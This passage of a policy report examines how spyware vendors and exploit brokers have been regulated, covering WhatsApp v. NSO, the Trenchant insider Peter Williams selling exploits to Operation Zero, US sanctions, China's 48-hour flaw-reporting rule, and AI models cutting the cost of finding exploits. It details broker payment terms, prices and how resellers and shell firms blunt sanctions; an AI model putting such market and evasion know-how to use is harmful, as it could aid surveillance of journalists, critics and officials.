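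### WhatsApp v. NSO

In 2019 NSO's customers used a flaw in WhatsApp to attack about 1,400 of its users. WhatsApp sued that October. After the courts rejected NSO's claim that it shared its customers' immunity, Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled in December 2024 that NSO had broken federal and Californian hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. NSO had sent its attack through WhatsApp's own servers, so WhatsApp could sue over what NSO did to its service without having to represent each user who was attacked.

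The case also produced evidence that no regulator had obtained. According to court documents unsealed in November 2024, a customer did little more than enter a phone number, and NSO's system then installed the spyware and retrieved the data. NSO had long maintained that only its customers operated Pegasus.

In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages, which serve to punish. The second sum was roughly 376 times the first. In October Hamilton found it excessive, as Kovacs (2025), in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*, reports. She capped it at nine times the compensation:

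9 × $444,719 ≈ $4.0 million.

Including the compensation, NSO owed about $4.4 million, less than two weeks of the spending Shohat had described. Six years of legal fees may well have cost NSO more.

The permanent injunction that came with the ruling was a bigger threat to NSO. It bars NSO from targeting WhatsApp or its users, and WhatsApp is a useful way into phones because so many people have it. NSO had warned that such an order could put it out of business. It appealed and asked for the order to be suspended during the appeal.

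So far the injunction has proved hard to enforce. In June 2026 Meta asked the court to hold NSO in contempt over new attempts to trick WhatsApp users into clicking malicious links (The Straits Times, *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO*, 2026). A Meta investigator had found 23 new accounts whose registration patterns, devices and connections resembled earlier NSO testing. On 16 October Hamilton refused the request because WhatsApp had not supplied "clear and convincing evidence" (Smalley, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, 2026). WhatsApp had withheld details of how it identified the accounts, fearing that spyware companies would learn to avoid detection.

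Hamilton called that a calculated risk. She found only that WhatsApp hadn't proved a breach of the injunction, not that NSO had obeyed it. Apple had faced the same choice in its own suit against NSO, which it dropped in September 2024. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at Access Now, told Smalley that demanding such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity" for the industry. That seems too strong, since WhatsApp won the original case, but each further attempt to enforce the injunction may require WhatsApp to reveal more of what it knows.

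### What the sellers' own checks achieved

NSO and Paragon both say they vet customers and act on abuse, and both have cut some off. NSO had disconnected ten government customers for abuse by the time of the 2024 court documents. A seller can therefore cut off a customer when it wants to, but at least ten governments had passed whatever checks NSO made before selling to them.

More recent cases aren't encouraging. In October 2026, weeks before Serbia's parliamentary elections, researchers reported finding Pegasus on the devices of prominent government critics. *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom* (Otto, 2026) lists a university rector who supported protests and a prosecutor who had investigated a property development linked to Donald Trump among the confirmed and suspected targets. NSO says its technology helps prevent terrorism and crime, but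 that purpose doesn't readily explain these targets.

Citizen Lab also found that Stelios Kouloglou, then a member of the European Parliament, was hacked with Pegasus while he sat on the parliament's committee investigating Pegasus. That committee started work in 2022, so at least one customer attacked a European lawmaker after the Entity Listing. *Despite Spyware Attacks on Its Own Officials, EU Response Falls Short* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) counts at least 18 EU officials and 10 members of the parliament among the known targets of commercial spyware. Researchers did not examine Kouloglou's phone until July 2026, so some current attacks may not come to light until the 2030s.

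Italy, a democracy with courts and a free press, was the kind of customer Paragon had promised to choose. Yet Paragon acted in the Italian case only after WhatsApp had warned the spyware's targets, and Citizen Lab concluded that its evidence called Paragon's safeguards into question.

Documented abuse can't show how many bad customers the companies turned away. NSO's earlier transparency reports gave some indication by listing how many customers it had rejected, investigated, suspended or dropped over human rights abuses, but the latest report omits those numbers. NSO may have favourable figures that it chose not to publish, though a company trying to impress the Commerce Department would have a strong reason to include them.

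### The market since 2021

The best public count of the commercial spyware industry comes from the Atlantic Council. The first edition, *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Roberts, Herr and colleagues, 2024), identified 435 companies and people in 42 countries. Graham and colleagues' update covers 561 in 46 countries between 1992 and 2024. The researchers started with companies that had advertised spyware, or that journalists, court records or leaks had linked to it, then traced investors, suppliers, holding companies and key people through corporate registers.

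The second edition added 130 names, but only 43 were new in 2024. The rest had been in business before then, but the researchers had missed them. Only four were spyware vendors, while 55 were individuals and 34 were investors. Much of the apparent growth therefore comes from better research into companies already on the list.

The number of American investors in the sample rose from 11 to 31, which made the United States the largest source of investors, ahead of Israel. Graham and colleagues report that all 20 newcomers invested in 2024, after the Entity Listings, the purchasing rule and the first Treasury sanctions. These measures clearly didn't deter American investors, though the count doesn't show how much each newcomer invested, and American records may be easier to find than those of Israel or the United Arab Emirates, whose registers reveal little.

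The researchers also found that companies kept changing their names, restructuring and moving between countries, much as they had before 2024. Founders kept starting new firms too. *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware* (Gee, 2024) describes how NSO's former chief, Shalev Hulio, went on to a string of cybersecurity ventures with old colleagues. NSO's Entity Listing doesn't cover those ventures, even if the same people bring the same skills to them.

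These data can't show how many companies the pressure closed. The researchers counted a company as active if they found no record that it had shut down, even when they found no sign of activity in 2024. That makes sense for a secretive trade, but the total would still include a firm that had quietly stopped selling.

Resellers also weaken sanctions, because a sanctions list is of limited use to a bank or supplier that sees only the reseller's name. In Mexico, ten resellers sold Pegasus to government buyers, apparently using misleading contracts that hid both the product and NSO's part in the sale. The 2026 report in the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* series calls the secrecy of such intermediaries a gap in current policy.

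The technology has also kept advancing. In 2025, for the first time, investigators attributed more zero-days to commercial spyware vendors than to state hacking groups, according to the security news site Dark Reading. The comparison covers only exploits that someone caught and traced, and states may hide theirs better. *AdFection* (2026) describes spyware that reaches its victims through targeted online advertising, which suggests vendors are still paying for new ways into phones.

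### Why some companies were easier to hurt

NSO was unusually vulnerable to sanctions, lawsuits and purchasing rules. It had a famous name, a large payroll and heavy debts, so it couldn't easily disappear and start again. It needed American technology to build its product and American platforms to deliver it. Its only customers were governments, and each depended on NSO for new exploits whenever Apple, Google or WhatsApp fixed a flaw. Losing a few customers or lenders therefore hurt it quickly.

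Any one listing hurt Intellexa and Candiru less because they could work through other companies and names. Sanctions on individuals work better against such firms, although Intellexa's continued activity suggests that they slow a group down more than they stop it. In December 2025 Amnesty International published leaked material that showed Intellexa staff connecting remotely to customers' Predator systems. A seller with that access can't credibly claim to know nothing about its customers' targets.

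Paragon responded most to the purchasing rule because it wanted American customers and owners. Threatening such a company with the loss of the American market may work better than punishing it after the fact, but the threat works much less well once the company has secured the contract.

Makers of hacking models share some of these weaknesses. A company that hosts its model needs chips, a payment service and usually investors, and Treasury sanctions could cut it off from most of them within days. Adding the company to the Entity List would do less, because it could make American chips harder to buy but the company could still download open-weight models.

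Like NSO, a contractor that delivers models privately to governments has few buyers, and may want American investors as badly as Paragon did. But its customers need it less, because a government with a capable model can look for new exploits on its own. The attacks also don't have to pass through a service like WhatsApp, whose owner has the money to sue and engineers who can recognise the seller's work.

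Someone like bebrws, who gives model weights away, has no customers, lenders or export contracts to lose. Sanctions on the uploader might, at most, discourage the next release.

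## How exploit brokers have been regulated

Spyware companies buy some of their exploits from independent researchers. Exploit brokers arrange many of these sales and also supply governments. Governments have had decades to regulate this trade, which has much in common with private deliveries of hacking models. In both, the product is a file, the sale is secret and the buyer is often an intelligence agency.

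### How a sale works

A researcher who can break into phones rarely knows which agencies are buying exploits, and few agencies would reply to a stranger. The broker knows both sides and also has to deal with their distrust of each other. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) explains that customers generally can't inspect an exploit before they buy it. They could copy the code if they saw it first, but if they pay first, they may get something that doesn't work.

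Brokers therefore test the exploit and pay in stages. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) describes the terms that Maor Shwartz, founder of the brokerage Q-recon, disclosed in 2019. Q-recon paid nothing until it had spent about two weeks checking that the exploit worked. It then paid part of the price and spread the rest over three to six months. Its commission was 15% for governments and 17% for companies.

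Paying for an exploit in instalments protects the buyer if the software's maker fixes the flaw. Hacking Team's leaked emails contain an example. In 2013 the company bought an exploit for Adobe's Flash Player from the Russian researcher Vitaliy Toropov for $45,000, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026). It paid half at first and the rest in two monthly instalments.

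That sale was non-exclusive, so Toropov could sell the same exploit to others. An exclusive buyer usually pays more, partly because each extra user raises the chance that a victim will notice the attack and the software's maker will fix the flaw. Hacking Team paid $80,500 for exclusive use of an Adobe Reader exploit listed at $100,000.

### Advertised prices and known buyers

Zerodium, founded in 2015, was the first broker to publish a full price list, according to Trend Micro's *Edge Under Siege*. The highest prices are for "full chains", sets of exploits that together let an attacker outside a device take control of it.

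| Broker | Date | Target | Highest advertised price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zerodium | November 2015 | iPhone | $500,000, briefly $1 million |
| Zerodium | September 2019 | Android phone | $2.5 million |
| Zerodium | September 2019 | iPhone | $2 million |
| Operation Zero | September 2023 | iPhone or Android phone | $20 million |
| Crowdfense | 2024 | iPhone | $7 million |
| Operation Zero | March 2025 | Telegram messaging app | $4 million |

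CERT-EU (2019), the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, recorded the 2019 prices. *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits* (Paganini, 2023) reported Operation Zero's first offer, and SecurityWeek's *Russian Firm Offers $4 Million for Telegram Exploits* reported the second. Zerodium appears to have closed in early 2025.

These are advertised prices, and a broker can attract attention by offering $20 million for an exploit that nobody has. *Confirmed Historical Prices* estimates that brokers usually pay 30% to 70% of their advertised maximum. Confirmed sales are much rarer than advertised prices. In 2016, the FBI paid the Australian firm Azimuth Security $900,000 for a way into the locked iPhone of a mass shooter in San Bernardino, California. A leaked budget for 2013 allocated the US National Security Agency $25.1 million to secretly buy software vulnerabilities.

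Western governments are among exploit brokers' main customers. One well-known middleman, "the grugq", said about 80% of his revenue came from American buyers, because they paid more. Zerodium resold mainly to agencies in NATO countries, according to ForkLog, while Operation Zero says it sells only outside NATO. This helps explain why the United States and its allies have been slow to restrict the trade.

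### What the law covers

Neither the United States nor the EU seems to have a law that licenses or forbids the sale of an exploit as such. An American researcher can find a flaw, write an exploit and sell it to an American broker who supplies the NSA, all without telling the software's maker. Other laws apply only when something else about the sale is wrong.

| Circumstance | United States | EU |
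|---|---|---|
| The seller intends to help criminals | Aiding and abetting, or conspiracy | National offences under Directive 2013/40, if the tool is primarily for crime |
| The exploit goes abroad | Export rules cover some related technology, but not the finished exploit | Much the same, with a catch-all for surveillance tools |
| The buyer is under sanctions | Nearly all dealings are illegal | Depends on the EU's own sanctions |
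| The seller stole the exploit | Theft of trade secrets | National laws on theft and trade secrets |

The last row was the basis of the best-known American prosecution of an exploit seller.

### Peter Williams and the stolen exploits

Peter Williams, an Australian, worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, an electronic spy agency, before joining a company that became part of Trenchant. The American defence contractor L3Harris bought Azimuth and another Australian firm in 2018, then combined them to form Trenchant. Trenchant sells exploits only to the US government and close allies.

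In April 2022 Williams created an email account under the name "John Taylor" and offered an exploit belonging to his employer, Trenchant, to Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* says the first contract was worth about $240,000. Over three years Williams sold eight tools under separate contracts, including one for $2 million in December 2023. He copied the code from Trenchant's offline network to a portable hard drive and removed anything that could identify him or the company.

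The contracts followed the usual pattern, in which the broker pays an initial sum after confirming that the code works and more if it keeps working. In one case Williams agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its code. Williams became general manager the same month, and the company had him oversee its internal investigation. It fired another employee, who denies any theft. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians, but he sold at least one more tool anyway. In June 2025, he signed a contract for another $500,000, knowing that the FBI was investigating. He met investigators days later and confessed in a subsequent interview when they showed him their evidence.

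On 29 October 2025 Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He also had to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and dozens of luxury items.

How much Williams earned and how much damage he did are less clear. The contracts provided for more than $4 million in total, and according to court documents he received over $1.3 million up front. *Confirmed Historical Prices* divides $1.3 million by eight and treats the result, about $162,000, as the average price of an exploit. That is probably too low, because it leaves out any later instalments. It is also a poor comparison with Operation Zero's $20 million offer, because that offer was for full chains and Williams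 sold components.

The official estimate of Trenchant's loss, $35 million, came from Williams, who told the FBI that two of the eight tools were worth about that much. Prosecutors asked for $35 million in restitution, but Zero Day later reported that the court ordered $10 million. Trenchant's own evidence of its losses is sealed.

Vetting customers did not protect Trenchant from a thief on its own staff. Mark Dowd of Azimuth told an interviewer that before L3Harris bought his firm, it took new customers only if existing ones introduced them, and did not automatically trust even Five Eyes agencies. If a contractor vetted buyers of a hacking model just as carefully, one manager with access to the weights could still steal them.

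### The sanctions on Operation Zero

On 24 February 2026, the day of the sentence, the US government sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and five associated people and companies. The Treasury said in its announcement, which digicatM reposted as *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network*, that Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user.

The government used two legal powers. The Treasury acted under Executive Order 13694, which covers malicious cyber activity that threatens US security or the economy. The State Department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act against Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and a Dubai company that Zelenyuk controls. This was the first use of the act, which took effect in January 2023 and targets foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from major thefts of American trade secrets. King & Spalding's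 *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the government must impose at least five of twelve listed penalties on each company. The government froze the companies' American property and restricted their access to loans, currency exchange, banking and investment.

Both actions depended on the theft. The Treasury also listed a second exploit broker, Advance Security Solutions, which operates in the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan. According to a notice in the Federal Register, the legal basis was that the company is owned by Azizjon Mamashoyev, whom the Treasury had sanctioned for helping Zelenyuk, not that it buys and resells exploits.

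The sanctions close one gap by making almost any deal between an American and Operation Zero illegal, whoever wrote the exploit. Before February 2026, an American who sold the company an exploit he had written himself, with no stolen code, would have been much harder to prosecute than Williams. The ban would also cover a new firm that Zelenyuk owned, though a researcher dealing with a stranger online may not know who owns the firm.

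The financial damage is harder to judge because public sources don't show how much business Operation Zero has lost. It paid Williams in cryptocurrency and looks for customers outside NATO, so it may need American banks less than NSO did. The State Department thinks Zelenyuk set up the Dubai company partly to get round earlier sanctions on Russian bank accounts.

American enforcement has sent one thief to prison and made a named foreign broker riskier to deal with. Crowdfense and other brokers that buy exploits from the people who wrote them can continue operating as before.

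### China's 48-hour rule

China regulates the flaws themselves. Its 2021 rules require newly discovered flaws to be reported to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, according to Ellis. Few makers can write, test and distribute a fix that quickly, so officials may learn of a flaw while every user is still exposed. If the ministry passes it to the security services, they can use it for attacks without paying a broker.

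There is little good evidence of how often this happens. Ellis cites research on China's national vulnerability database, which published flaws before its American counterpart 43% of the time, but only 3% of the time when Chinese hacking groups were exploiting them. The database's operators also later changed 267 publication dates. This is good evidence that officials held back useful flaws, but the figures appear to predate the 2021 rules, so they can't show what the rules changed.

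Trend Micro found that several Chinese programmes, including one called Nvwa, once advertised openly for exploits, and that recent regulatory changes had driven most of them out of public view. Those programmes may have closed, or may now buy exploits privately.

China's security agencies were still paying private hackers. Documents leaked from the contractor i-Soon in 2024 show prices of $10,000 to $75,000 for access to one email inbox. The agencies paid for access, so i-Soon could use whatever exploit or stolen password worked.

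A reporting rule for hacking models would need to avoid creating the same stockpile of unfixed flaws. One of OpenAI's models has already helped researchers exploit 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel. If a ministry received such findings before the maintainers had fixed the flaws, officials would hold a very valuable list that anyone who broke into the ministry could steal.

### Whether cheap models replace brokers

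AI has made some flaws much cheaper to find. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. No generally available model found it in May 2026, but one did in July for $43, and another test in September took 13 minutes and cost $4.24. Xint sells AI tools for finding flaws, and it already knew this one existed. An attacker would also have to pay for searches that found nothing, and then turn the flaw into a working exploit.

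The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reports that researchers at XBOW, an automated-testing company, used a public OpenAI model to build an exploit chain in six days. The chain used three flaws to get from Chrome to running code on Windows, and the article put its value at $250,000. Google has fixed all three flaws.

More supply can lower prices. In 2019, according to Vice, Zerodium cut one of its prices and said it had begun to refuse some iPhone exploits because it was receiving so many. The 588 Linux flaws give an idea of how large the supply is now. Crowdfense's 2024 list offered $100,000 for an exploit that gives an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine. If all 588 had qualified, they would have cost Crowdfense $58.8 million, nearly twice its programme's whole budget.

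AI also shortens an exploit's life, because defenders run the same models on the same software. D'Antoine calls an exploit for heavily searched software a "half-day": its maker doesn't know about the flaw yet, but probably will soon. Staged payment shifts some of that risk to the researcher. Suppose a patch would have cancelled the remaining instalments in Toropov's $45,000 sale. With a 10% chance of a patch each month, Toropov could expect

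$22,500 + 0.9 × $11,250 + 0.9² × $11,250 ≈ $41,700.

If AI raised the monthly chance of the exploit ceasing to work to 40%, the expected payment would fall to $33,300, even if the agreed price stayed the same. The buyer would lose more, because the exploit's average life would drop from ten months to two and a half.

If phone makers use AI to remove the easier flaws, the few remaining full exploit chains may rise in price. Ellis expects the market to split, with cheap exploits for poorly maintained products and very expensive ones for phones, where experts with AI still do better than AI alone.

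No public data from 2026 show whether cheap AI has changed exploit prices. When Trend Micro surveyed price lists early in the year, Crowdfense's dated from 2024 and Zerodium's was historical. The security company BI.ZONE studied advertisements for zero-days on criminal forums between January and October. Antipov (2026), in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*, reports that Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the offers and that some deals closed in under six hours. By November, 77% of the flaws on offer still had no public description, according to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026). People were evidently still buying exploits despite cheap AI, although some sellers may have been lying about what they had. The published findings do not show how prices changed over time.

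Brokers also do work that a model doesn't, such as finding buyers, testing exploits and hiding buyers' and sellers' names from each other. But a government with its own capable model may not need brokers for ordinary targets. In 2011 the American company Endgame offered 25 zero-days a year for $2.5 million. A contractor could now deliver a model that keeps looking for new zero-days. Export officials and investigators would then have one sale to discover instead of a new batch every year.
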